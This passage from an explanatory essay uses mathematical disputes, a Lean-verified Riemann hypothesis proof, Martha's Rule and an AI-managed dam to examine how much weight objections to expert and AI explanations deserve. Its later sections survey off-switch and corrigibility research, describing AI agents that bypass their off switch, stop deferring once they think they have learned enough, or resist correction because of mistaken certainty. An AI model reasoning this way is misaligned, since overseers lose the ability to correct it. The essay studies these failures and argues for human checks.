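Naming the disputed step doesn't guarantee a quick settlement either. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with no common factor, where *a* + *b* = *c*. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many cases have a *c* larger than the product raised to that power.

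Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a proof of about 500 pages in 2012. It relied on a theory he had built largely alone, so even specialists had a great deal to learn before they could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto discussing it with him. They then wrote a report locating a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third of his four papers, and said that small changes could not repair it.

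Mochizuki's argument compares several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps consistent track of how the copies match, the crucial inequality no longer gives a useful bound. Mochizuki replied that they had treated some copies as identical when his theory has to keep them distinct, and that their objection came from fundamental misunderstandings.

Both sides could be describing the same conversation accurately, each from its own point of view. Removing the distinctions between the copies destroys the proof, as Mochizuki said, if those distinctions contribute to the argument, but reveals that the proof was empty if they don't. Calling the objection a misunderstanding doesn't help an outsider choose, because it assumes that the distinctions matter, which Scholze and Stix deny.

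Number theorists outside the dispute had independently reported getting stuck at Corollary 3.12. That would be likely if the step contained a gap, but also if it were simply the hardest in the papers. A small group of mathematicians, many of them close to Mochizuki, said they had followed the proof and found it correct. A journal belonging to Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Outsiders could reasonably give more weight to Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018 and had a record of understanding difficult work quickly. Mochizuki may have known the new theory better than anyone, but Scholze was hardly the weaker reasoner in general.

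In 2025 Mochizuki wrote favourably about translating his theory into Lean, the proof-checking language. By the end of that year nobody had completed a formal version. If someone completes one, it will answer Scholze and Stix's objection. If an attempt stalls at Corollary 3.12, the dispute could easily continue, because Mochizuki could say that the people translating his theory had misunderstood it too. A proof of the abc conjecture by some other method would show that his conclusion was right but would not fill the gap that Scholze and Stix allege in his proof.

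### What a proof checker settles

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a proof-checking program can do when somebody translates a whole proof into its language. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Levent Alpöge released his, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said versions in ordinary writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

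An objector could have a serious doubt about a proof of that size without finding an error, because a single false step could invalidate the proof and a reader who checked only a sample would probably have missed it.

Lean deals with this doubt by checking every step of a proof. The proof's author writes the theorem's statement and the proof in a formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary moves, such as applying an earlier theorem or replacing something with its equal. A fairly small program called the *kernel* then checks each move against a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any move breaks them. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI found the proof, or on how persuasive anyone finds it. An argument with a hidden false step, like the obfuscated ones that defeat human judges, fails at that step.

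This settles objections to the inferences, whether or not they point to a specific step, but it leaves some others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, had described those eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, went through his list and certified the proof the day after its release.

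| What someone could still object | What the checkers did | What people still have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | They used Mathlib's own definition, which experts had vetted | Those experts' reading of the definition |
| The code proves some other statement | Two separate tools compared its theorem with a file that contains only the definition | The two comparison tools |
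| The proof assumes something it shouldn't | They listed every axiom the theorem depends on | The three axioms on the list |
| The checker has a bug | They ran several kernels by different programmers | The rules that all the kernels share |

A formal statement can easily differ from the intended one. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, meant to say that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed. It would reject any attempted proof, but a slip in the other direction could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

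How much a reader should worry about this depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis needs only definitions that Mathlib already contains. Just stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For a proof that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions and had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" at face value would have assumed so.

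An *axiom* is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Someone could cheat by adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, so it matters which axioms a proof uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. Another lets a proof choose an item from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. A few mathematicians object to unrestricted choice, but the same objection applies to much of modern mathematics.

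The kernel could also have a bug. Buzzard mentions that Lean had one that could have let through a false proof. A second kernel, written by a different programmer in a different language, is unlikely to contain the same bug. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one such kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Sutherland's run of nanoda took less than half an hour. The kernels all apply the same rules, so none of them would catch a flaw in the rules themselves, but logicians have studied those rules for decades.

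Buzzard reports that when Anthropic asked him to examine 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could check the code only after the company lent him access to a far larger machine. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and Sutherland had most of his results within hours of the release. A sceptic without a large computer still had to trust somebody, but could choose among many people who had no stake in the result.

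None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein began a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. Its second version, two days after the announcement, had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. A mathematician complained on the first day that the proof was needlessly long, and Alpöge had said he expected the argument to become far simpler. On 25 November a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than 0.5% of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The complaint was correct, but it had no bearing on whether the theorem was true.

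Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft on behalf of a colleague, Alessandro Masullo, that was supposed to prove the same hypothesis. The draft was nearly readable, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems at specific places in it. Alpöge's unreadable proof caused general unease, which the checkers removed. So a reader's ability to follow a proof was a poor guide to which one to believe, although it helped people find what was wrong with the draft.

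### A second team at the bedside

A hospital can check a disputed medical judgment by asking other doctors. Martha Mills, aged 13, died in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developing sepsis in an English hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to a news release from NHS England (2026). Under Martha's Rule, which the health service began to introduce in 2024, patients, relatives and staff who still think nobody is responding to a patient's decline can ask a different team for an urgent review.

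Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that people made more than 19,000 such calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July 2026. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives complete figures on what followed, but only up to March 2026.

| Outcome of calls, September 2024 to March 2026 | Number | Share of all calls |
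|---|---|---|
| All calls | 13,481 | 100% |
| The call concerned acute deterioration | 4,336 | 32% |
| The review led to a transfer or specialist referral | 574 | 4.3% |
| The review led to some other change in treatment | 1,930 | 14.3% |

In another news release, NHS England (2026) called 524 of the interventions in the first 18 months potentially life-saving. That figure appears to count the same group of interventions that had reached 574 a month later, and the group is broader than "potentially life-saving" suggests. It includes 203 referrals to specialists or specialist wards and 78 outcomes recorded only as "other". Transfers to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, where patients are monitored more closely than on an ordinary ward, come to 200, or 1.5% of all calls.

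This is the only case in the set where someone counted the objections that led to no action as well as those that did. Of the calls, 18.6% led to a transfer or a change. This is the chance of a problem given that someone called, which is what the director wants at the end of his calculation. The hit rate is the share of problems that someone called about, and finding it would also require knowing how many patients had a problem that prompted no call.

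The table below shows how much depends on the unknown number of patients who had a problem that the ward team was missing. Each figure in the first column is a guess at that number. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, and people made 1,180 calls in March 2026. If 18.6% of those calls were justified, that is about 219 calls.

| Assumed share of admissions with a missed problem | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a call |
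|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.6% | 0.064% | 228 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.065% | 23 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.067% | 4.3 |

A call is informative in every row because so few people make one, but the same hospital records fit a ratio of 4 or of more than 200. The absence of a call is barely reassuring in any row. Even in the top row, more than five in six missed problems prompt no justified call. Many patients have no visitors, don't know about the scheme or don't want to offend their doctors.

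The count of 219 is also uncertain. A new team may order a scan or start antibiotics as a precaution or because the family is worried, so a change of treatment doesn't prove that the first plan was wrong. The ward team might also have made the same change an hour later. On the other hand, reviewers classed 3,340 calls as clinical concerns other than acute deterioration, including 392 about delayed investigations and 494 about medication problems. Some of those callers had found a real mistake, but the 18.6% excludes them.

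A further 3,360 calls, a quarter of the total, were about communication, including plans for going home. In many of these, the treatment may have been sound but poorly explained. The figures also don't record how much the ward team had tried to answer the caller first, so they mix objections that survived an explanation with objections raised without one.

Relatives and patients know less medicine than staff do, and 29% of relatives' calls and 20% of patients' calls were about acute deterioration, against 60% of staff calls. But relatives called so much more often that they made 2,814 of the 4,336 deterioration calls. Hospitals also use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 to March 2026, they recorded a score before 2,255 deterioration calls. In 81% of these, the score would not have triggered a review, and 69% of those patients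 then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Relatives know how a patient usually looks and talks, which the score doesn't measure. NHS England advises against using these figures to compare the scheme with the score. Without a group of similar patients whose families could not call, nobody can say how many lives the calls saved. A three-year study of the scheme began in July 2026.

### Why policy advice rarely gets such a check

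The dam's director has no check as decisive as 120 rounds of a game show. He could operate the reservoir on the AI's schedule and see whether the towns flood, but he would get only one result a year, in autumn. Suppose a sound schedule carries a 1% chance of a flood each year and a flawed one carries 3%. A year without a flood is nearly as likely under either, so it lowers the odds of a flaw by only about 2%. Thirty years in a row without a flood would lower them by a little less than half, but by then the river, the towns and the climate will have changed, and the AI that wrote the schedule will be out of date. A flood would be stronger evidence, since it would triple the odds of a flaw, but the director is trying to prevent one.

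Economic and social advice has the same difficulty, often in a worse form. A government that raises interest rates can't see what would have happened if it had left them alone. Sometimes it can run a trial, with some towns or schools following the new policy and others not. But a policy that works in twenty towns this year may fail in the rest of the country five years later, whereas the Monty Hall classes could repeat the same game under the same rules as often as they liked.

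A proof checker could help with part of the dam dispute. Someone could write a formal statement that the water stays below the crest for every pattern of inflow in a certain set, and a program could check a proof of it. If the proof passed, the engineer would have to give up any claim that the AI had miscalculated. She could still object that next November's storm might not belong to the set, or that the model of the gates leaves out the frost. The proof would narrow her objection to a specific premise, but someone would still need to examine the gates and the weather.

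Disputes about values are harder to settle with an independent check. To check whether a schedule strikes the right balance between farms and towns, someone must first write down what the right balance is, and that is what the farmers and the townspeople disagree about. Once the AI has a formula for the balance, a program can confirm that the schedule fits it, but this doesn't answer an objector who rejects the formula. She is in the same position as the reader who asked which rules the game-show host was following.

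### Why famous cases mislead

The share of objectors who win in these stories doesn't show how often surviving objections are right, because people retell a dispute when the outcome surprised them. Suppose experts face 1,000 surviving objections and 20 are right. If writers retell half of the 20 and one in a hundred of the others, the published stories will contain 10 correct objections and about 10 wrong ones. A reader who counted them would conclude that objectors are right half the time, when the true figure is 2%. Simpson's counterexample became famous because a celebrated mathematician had been wrong for so long. Mathematicians who receive a mistaken counterexample usually answer it in private, and nobody writes about it.

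The Monty Hall letters are famous for the opposite surprise, that so many educated people were wrong about a short puzzle. They give some reason to be cautious when many objectors share an intuition, but we can't tell from them how often such crowds are wrong. Disputes that get settled are also a selected group. Four of the five cases here come from mathematics, partly because mathematicians can sometimes prove each other wrong. The sheep farmers and the government's scientists had to wait years for evidence, some of which nobody had ever collected.

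The gaps between the people in these disputes were also small compared with the one there might be between people and a far superior AI. Simpson and Voevodsky had similar training, and so did Scholze and Mochizuki. Vos Savant's critics could have checked her answer by playing the game at home. A doctor knows far more medicine than a patient's mother, but not enough about persuasion to make her doubt what she can see. An AI that understood its listener well enough might persuade them to drop a sound objection that would have survived any human's explanation, and people could not foresee this from the record of human disputes.

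The Riemann proof comes closest to a case where the explainer is far more capable, since Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The checkers could trust the result without trusting Claude because the kernel's rules are simple enough for people to understand, however difficult the proof. Martha's Rule instead depends on a second team about as skilled as the first. If an AI has better medical or political judgement than any person, someone who doubts it has no such team to call. They can ask another AI, but if its developers trained it on much the same data by much the same methods, it may only repeat the first one's mistake.

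## Deciding whether to act while the objection stands

The dam's director has to choose a schedule before the rains start, even if the engineer's objection is still unsettled. The objection bears on how likely a flaw is, but his decision should also depend on how much harm a flawed schedule would cause, how much good a sound one would do, and what he would lose by waiting. He could reasonably accept a 3% chance of a flaw in a plan to repaint the gates, but perhaps not in a plan that could flood a town.

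### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice from the machine's side. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

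If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting for their decision than by acting. If the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting, because the person's decision, unlike an accidental shutdown, is evidence of whether the plan is good.

Suppose the AI's plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. Deferring to a perfect objector is worth 9, because she stops only the harmful plans. If the objector is right with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

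0.9 × 10*p* − 0.1 × 40(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 4.

This is more than 5 when *p* is above 9/13, or about 0.69. The table repeats the calculation for smaller chances of harm.

| Chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect objector | Deferring pays if she is right more than | Likelihood ratio her objections need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 69% of the time | 2.25 |
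| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 96% | 24.75 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 99.6% | about 250 |

The last column also applies to objectors who judge one kind of case better than the other. Stopping a harmful plan gains 40 and stopping a good one loses 10, so deferring is better when the likelihood ratio exceeds (chance of good × 10) ÷ (chance of harm × 40).

The surer an AI is that its action is harmless, the less reason it has to defer to the same objector. An objector who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4. The AI should defer to her if it estimates a 10% chance of harm, but not if it estimates a 1% chance.

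*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks her benefit is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If it thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. On these numbers, asking is better than booking in the first case unless the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, at least 31% of the time. In the second case, an error rate of just over 1% makes asking worse than booking.

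Two other analyses support the link between confidence and deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is very certain what an irrational person wants has less incentive to allow a shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain when the person's rationality is limited.

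### When the explainer is sure of the wrong thing

Ignoring a mediocre objector is sensible if the explainer's confidence is justified, but that confidence may come from a wrong model of what people want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from her orders and then did what they calculated was best for her. When a robot's model left out some of the features she cared about, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did less damage than leaving out relevant ones.

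A robot of this kind won't follow an order if none of the preferences it can model would make that order the best choice. If the AI at the dam can't represent the townspeople's wish not to live below a full reservoir, the engineer's request to lower the water may look to it like a plain mistake, and more data about storms would not correct this.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys, for example, its first ten orders and checks how many of them fit its model. If too many look like mistakes, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features, and by the end the others had done no worse. Likewise, if the AI calls several objections in a row irrational, the director could treat that as a warning about the AI's model.

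*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove an AI's reason to obey an order to stop. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, and a safe alternative is worth 1. An AI with a plus sign in place of a minus sign calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. It therefore prefers that plan whatever the person wants, and her orders can't change its choice. Carey assumes a 10% chance of the error, and the resulting losses make using the AI worse than having no AI. If the designers hard-code the AI to stop on command, the average result rises to 0.9. But the loss returns if the AI can find a way around the point where the person can stop it.

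An explainer may also stop deferring because it believes it has nothing left to learn from an objection. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI that has all of a person's information can do as well as possible without ever deferring to her. If each has information the other lacks, the best policy may be to defer only sometimes. In one example, a person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system, and the AI knows which system its code works on. Code for the new system would crash the old one, while code for the old system does little harm on the new one. If the AI always defers, the pair's average payoff is 1. If it defers only on code for the new system and runs code for the old one without asking, their average payoff is 1.75.

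By this reasoning, once the engineer has told the AI everything she knows about the gates, the AI has no reason to wait for her verdict. The same can happen with preferences. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that defers only to learn will stop deferring when it thinks it has learned all it can. It may resist correction even before then, because it expects to do better by learning on its own and acting later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

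This may do no harm if the AI has learned people's preferences correctly, but it is dangerous if the AI has learned the wrong ones and become certain of them. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI built to serve human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, because it is uncertain about that, but asking won't help if it never doubts that they want paperclips.

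At the dam, an AI that had studied the engineer for years might predict her objection. Hearing it would then teach the AI nothing, even if she was right, so the duty to wait shouldn't depend entirely on the AI's own estimate of what waiting is worth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason by proving that if an AI simply maximises a single reward function, no choice of that function will make it meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every situation of a broad class. The director can make the duty independent of the AI's calculation by keeping control of the gates and using his own estimate of the risk.

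### The case against waiting

Waiting usually loses some of a plan's value. Garber and colleagues note that the original result about deference holds only if getting human feedback loses none. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, a perfect objector adds 4 to the plan's value, so the AI should act at once if waiting for her reduces that value by more than 4. An objector who is right 80% of the time adds 1.4. When the chance of harm is 1%, even a perfect objector adds only 0.4, which is less than a delay would lose if it used up a twentieth of a sound plan's benefit.

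Some people should not have a veto. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues prove that when a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of that person can do better on average than one that always obeys. Giving more people a veto also blocks more sound plans. If ten people can each block a plan, and each independently objects to 20% of sound plans, only about 11% of sound plans will go ahead.

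Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight more broadly. He says that people using AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

This is a good reason not to treat the engineer's confidence as decisive. But it supports deferring to the AI only if the AI's advice is better than hers on the point in dispute and the AI is trying to help. Someone who commits in advance to obeying an AI gives up the chance to stop it if its aims are bad. Himmelreich's argument is also limited to how people judge difficulty, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer who has seen a gate stick.

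### Testing the objector before relying on her

These arguments lead to different answers for different objectors, so the director needs to measure how reliable the engineer is. Planting ten errors in the forty pages would show him only her hit rate. To also learn her false-alarm rate, he could ask independent hydrologists to choose 100 explanations they have found sound and plant a serious error in each of another 100. She would read them mixed with real ones, without knowing which were which. The AI would answer her objections as many times as it would in a real dispute, and the director would count the objections that survived.

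If she still objected to 60 of the 100 flawed explanations and 15 of the 100 sound ones, her likelihood ratio would be 4, with a margin of error from about 2.4 to 6.6. With only 20 of each and the same rates, the margin would be 1.3 to 12. Nobody has time to read 200 forty-page arguments, so he would probably have to use single pages or short sections, which test her less well on errors that involve the whole document.

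Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, partly because the hydrologists can plant only errors they can think of. If they change a figure on page 12, it may no longer match page 30, whereas a false assumption in the original would affect both pages in the same way. The AI's own checks have also already missed any real error. An honest AI may notice a planted error and admit it, and if the director orders it to defend the error anyway, it may argue differently than it would for a mistake it believed.

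Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used planted faults to test a set of automatic checks on computer programs. The checks caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. The sixteenth rearranged the user's original list, but the only check for that fault used a list that was already in order, so the fault didn't show. Whoever chose that list had overlooked the case of an unordered one, and people who plant flaws can make the same kind of mistake. Gozel also found two checks that tested for things the tasks didn't require, so the director should make sure that the explanations he treats as sound have no flaws.

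If the engineer finds 60% of planted flaws but would find only 30% of real ones, her ratio falls from 4 to 2. The director should therefore treat the test result as an optimistic estimate.

He can also test whether she can solve such problems without help. Gozel studied AI models that judge programs written by another AI. Each new batch of programs built on the best-scoring ones from the previous round. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 wrong programs scored highly. The winning program merged ranges that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge praised the line that caused the error.

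In *commit-first judging*, the judge solves the task before it sees the programs, then compares each one with its own solution. On one task, this reduced the number of wrong programs with high scores to zero in both runs. But on another task, reading lengths of time from text, the judge's own solution was wrong, so the method replaced the errors in the programs' reasoning with the judge's errors. The number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75.

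Gozel therefore suggests asking a judge to solve the tasks first and checking its answers. Neither of the two judges tested could solve the second task in three attempts. On the first task, the larger judge succeeded once in three attempts and the smaller one every time. The smaller judge had also been much harder to fool by ordinary means, giving high scores to only 4 of 96 wrong programs. This is useful evidence that the larger model isn't always the better judge, but it comes from very few tasks. The larger judge's one success in three would also have poorly predicted how well the commit-first method worked on the first task, where the judge happened to commit to a correct solution.

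The director could ask the engineer to work out the releases for a past wet autumn before she sees the AI's answer. If she usually gets them right, her disagreement with the AI deserves more weight. If she can't solve any problems about storm statistics, asking her to answer first would only give her a wrong answer to defend. She might still be able to check the AI's work, because spotting an error can be easier than finding the solution.

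### Counting several objections

Suppose five engineers object, each with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so one objection has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they judge independently, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243. If they all rely on the same old flood chart, they will all object or all agree, and the combined ratio is still 3. The director may not know whether they share a source, so the table shows how the ratio depends on the chance that they do, assuming the chance of a flaw was 1% before they spoke.

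| Chance that all five share one source | Likelihood ratio of five objections | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 71% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 6.1% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 3 | 2.9% |

A 10% chance that five engineers' objections share a source removes nearly all the extra weight that five objections would carry over one. Five independent engineers would almost never all object to a sound schedule, so when all five do object, a shared mistake becomes a much more likely explanation.

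Shared sources can be hard to see. Gozel examined 24 ready-made set-ups for AI judges from eight widely used software frameworks. Nine of them told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the proposed answer already in view, an approach that earlier research had found ineffective. All nine descended from a single prompt, and Gozel traced the copying by a typing error copied with it. Someone who didn't know this could mistake them for nine independent decisions in favour of the approach.

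The director should ask each engineer separately what her objection rests on, before they discuss it.

### Veto, check or recorded dissent

A surviving objection could block the schedule, trigger an independent check, or be recorded while the schedule goes ahead. To compare these rules, suppose the AI proposes 1,000 schedules, of which 10 are flawed. A sound schedule gains 10 units over the old rule curve. The engineer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A check reduces the gain by 2 units, catches 90% of flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of sound schedules, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The last three columns show the total gain for three sizes of flood damage.

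| Rule | Sound schedules blocked | Flawed schedules adopted | Total if a flaw costs 40 | Total if it costs 400 | Total if it costs 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her objection is a veto | 198 | 4 | 7,760 | 6,320 | −8,080 |
| Her objection triggers a check | about 10 | 4.6 | 9,209 | 7,553 | −9,007 |
| Her dissent goes on record | 0 | 10 | 9,500 | 5,900 | −30,100 |
| Someone checks every schedule | about 50 | 1 | 7,365 | 7,005 | 3,405 |

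Recording the dissent is best when a flaw does modest damage, because stopping or checking 204 schedules would lose more than catching the few flaws would save. When a flaw does damage of 400, a check triggered by the objection is best, because it catches nearly as many flaws as a veto and blocks far fewer sound schedules. When the damage is 4,000, any rule that depends on the engineer objecting is too weak, since she never opposes 4 of the 10 flawed schedules. The director should then check every schedule, or keep the old curve if he can't.

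If an objection triggers a check rather than a veto, someone objecting in bad faith can delay a sound schedule but can't stop it for good. Martha's Rule lets objections trigger checks in this way in English hospitals. A veto makes more sense when nobody can do a check in time and the harm would be permanent, or when the decision belongs to the objector, such as whether to sell her own land.

Recording dissent takes little effort, but it can easily become a way to ignore people politely. It is more useful if the engineer writes down what she expects to go wrong and when, and the director agrees on what he will do if it does. Her predictions also add to the record of how often she is right.

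The director should settle several things before the AI gives its first explanation:

- The number of explanation rounds, perhaps two. Otherwise the AI can keep replying until she gives up, and her measured hit rate will no longer apply if she faced fewer replies in the test.
- Her verdict before she hears the AI's case, so that he can see whether the explanation changed it. If the possible harm is severe, this first verdict could trigger the check even if she later withdraws it.
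- Who will do the check. The AI shouldn't choose the person, who shouldn't depend on its simulations.
- What happens if the check isn't finished in time.

None of these rules helps with flaws that only the AI can see. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket that the operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a fast retrieval is hazardous. At those odds the retrieval is still worth 49 units to her on average, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 units and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load may well fall. If the two had agreed that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, it would have asked and she would have stopped the retrieval. The director can likewise agree with the AI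 that it will request a review only when it has found a hazard, though this will help only if the AI wants him to know about the hazard.

### The choice at the dam

The engineer still can't name the faulty page, but she thinks the schedule will fail in a bad November. Before she objected, the director put the chance of a flaw at 1.5%, including the chance that the AI's aims conflict with his. Her ratio in the planted-flaw test was 4, and he halves it to 2 because real flaws are probably harder to find. With that ratio, her objection raises the chance of a flaw to about 3%.

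Suppose a flood would cost 40 times what the new schedule gains in a year. At a 3% risk, adopting the schedule has an expected loss of about 1.2 times the yearly gain and an expected gain of about 1, so he should hold it back for now. Without her objection, the risk would have been 1.5% and the expected loss 0.6, so he should have adopted it. Her objection changes the right decision even though the schedule is still 97% likely to be sound.

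If the AI made the same calculation from its own 0.5% estimate, her objection would raise that to only 1%, and the AI would go ahead. The director and the AI can agree on how reliable the engineer is and still reach opposite decisions, so he needs to settle beforehand whose estimate to use.

The rains are six weeks away, and an outside hydrologist can check the schedule in three. If she catches 90% of flaws and wrongly faults 5% of sound schedules, a report of no flaws would lower the risk to about 0.3%, and he could adopt the schedule with the engineer's dissent on record. If she reports a flaw, the risk would rise to about 35%, and he should keep the old curve while the AI responds. He should also keep it if she hasn't finished when the rains start, because the farms can recover from a summer without the extra water more easily than the towns can from a flood.

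Meanwhile, he can adopt part of the schedule. He can start using the AI's spring releases, since the engineer's objection is to the high autumn level, or he can raise the autumn level by a quarter of what the AI proposes. If he raises it, he and the engineer can agree on a water level at which the operators will return to the old curve without asking the AI for another explanation.
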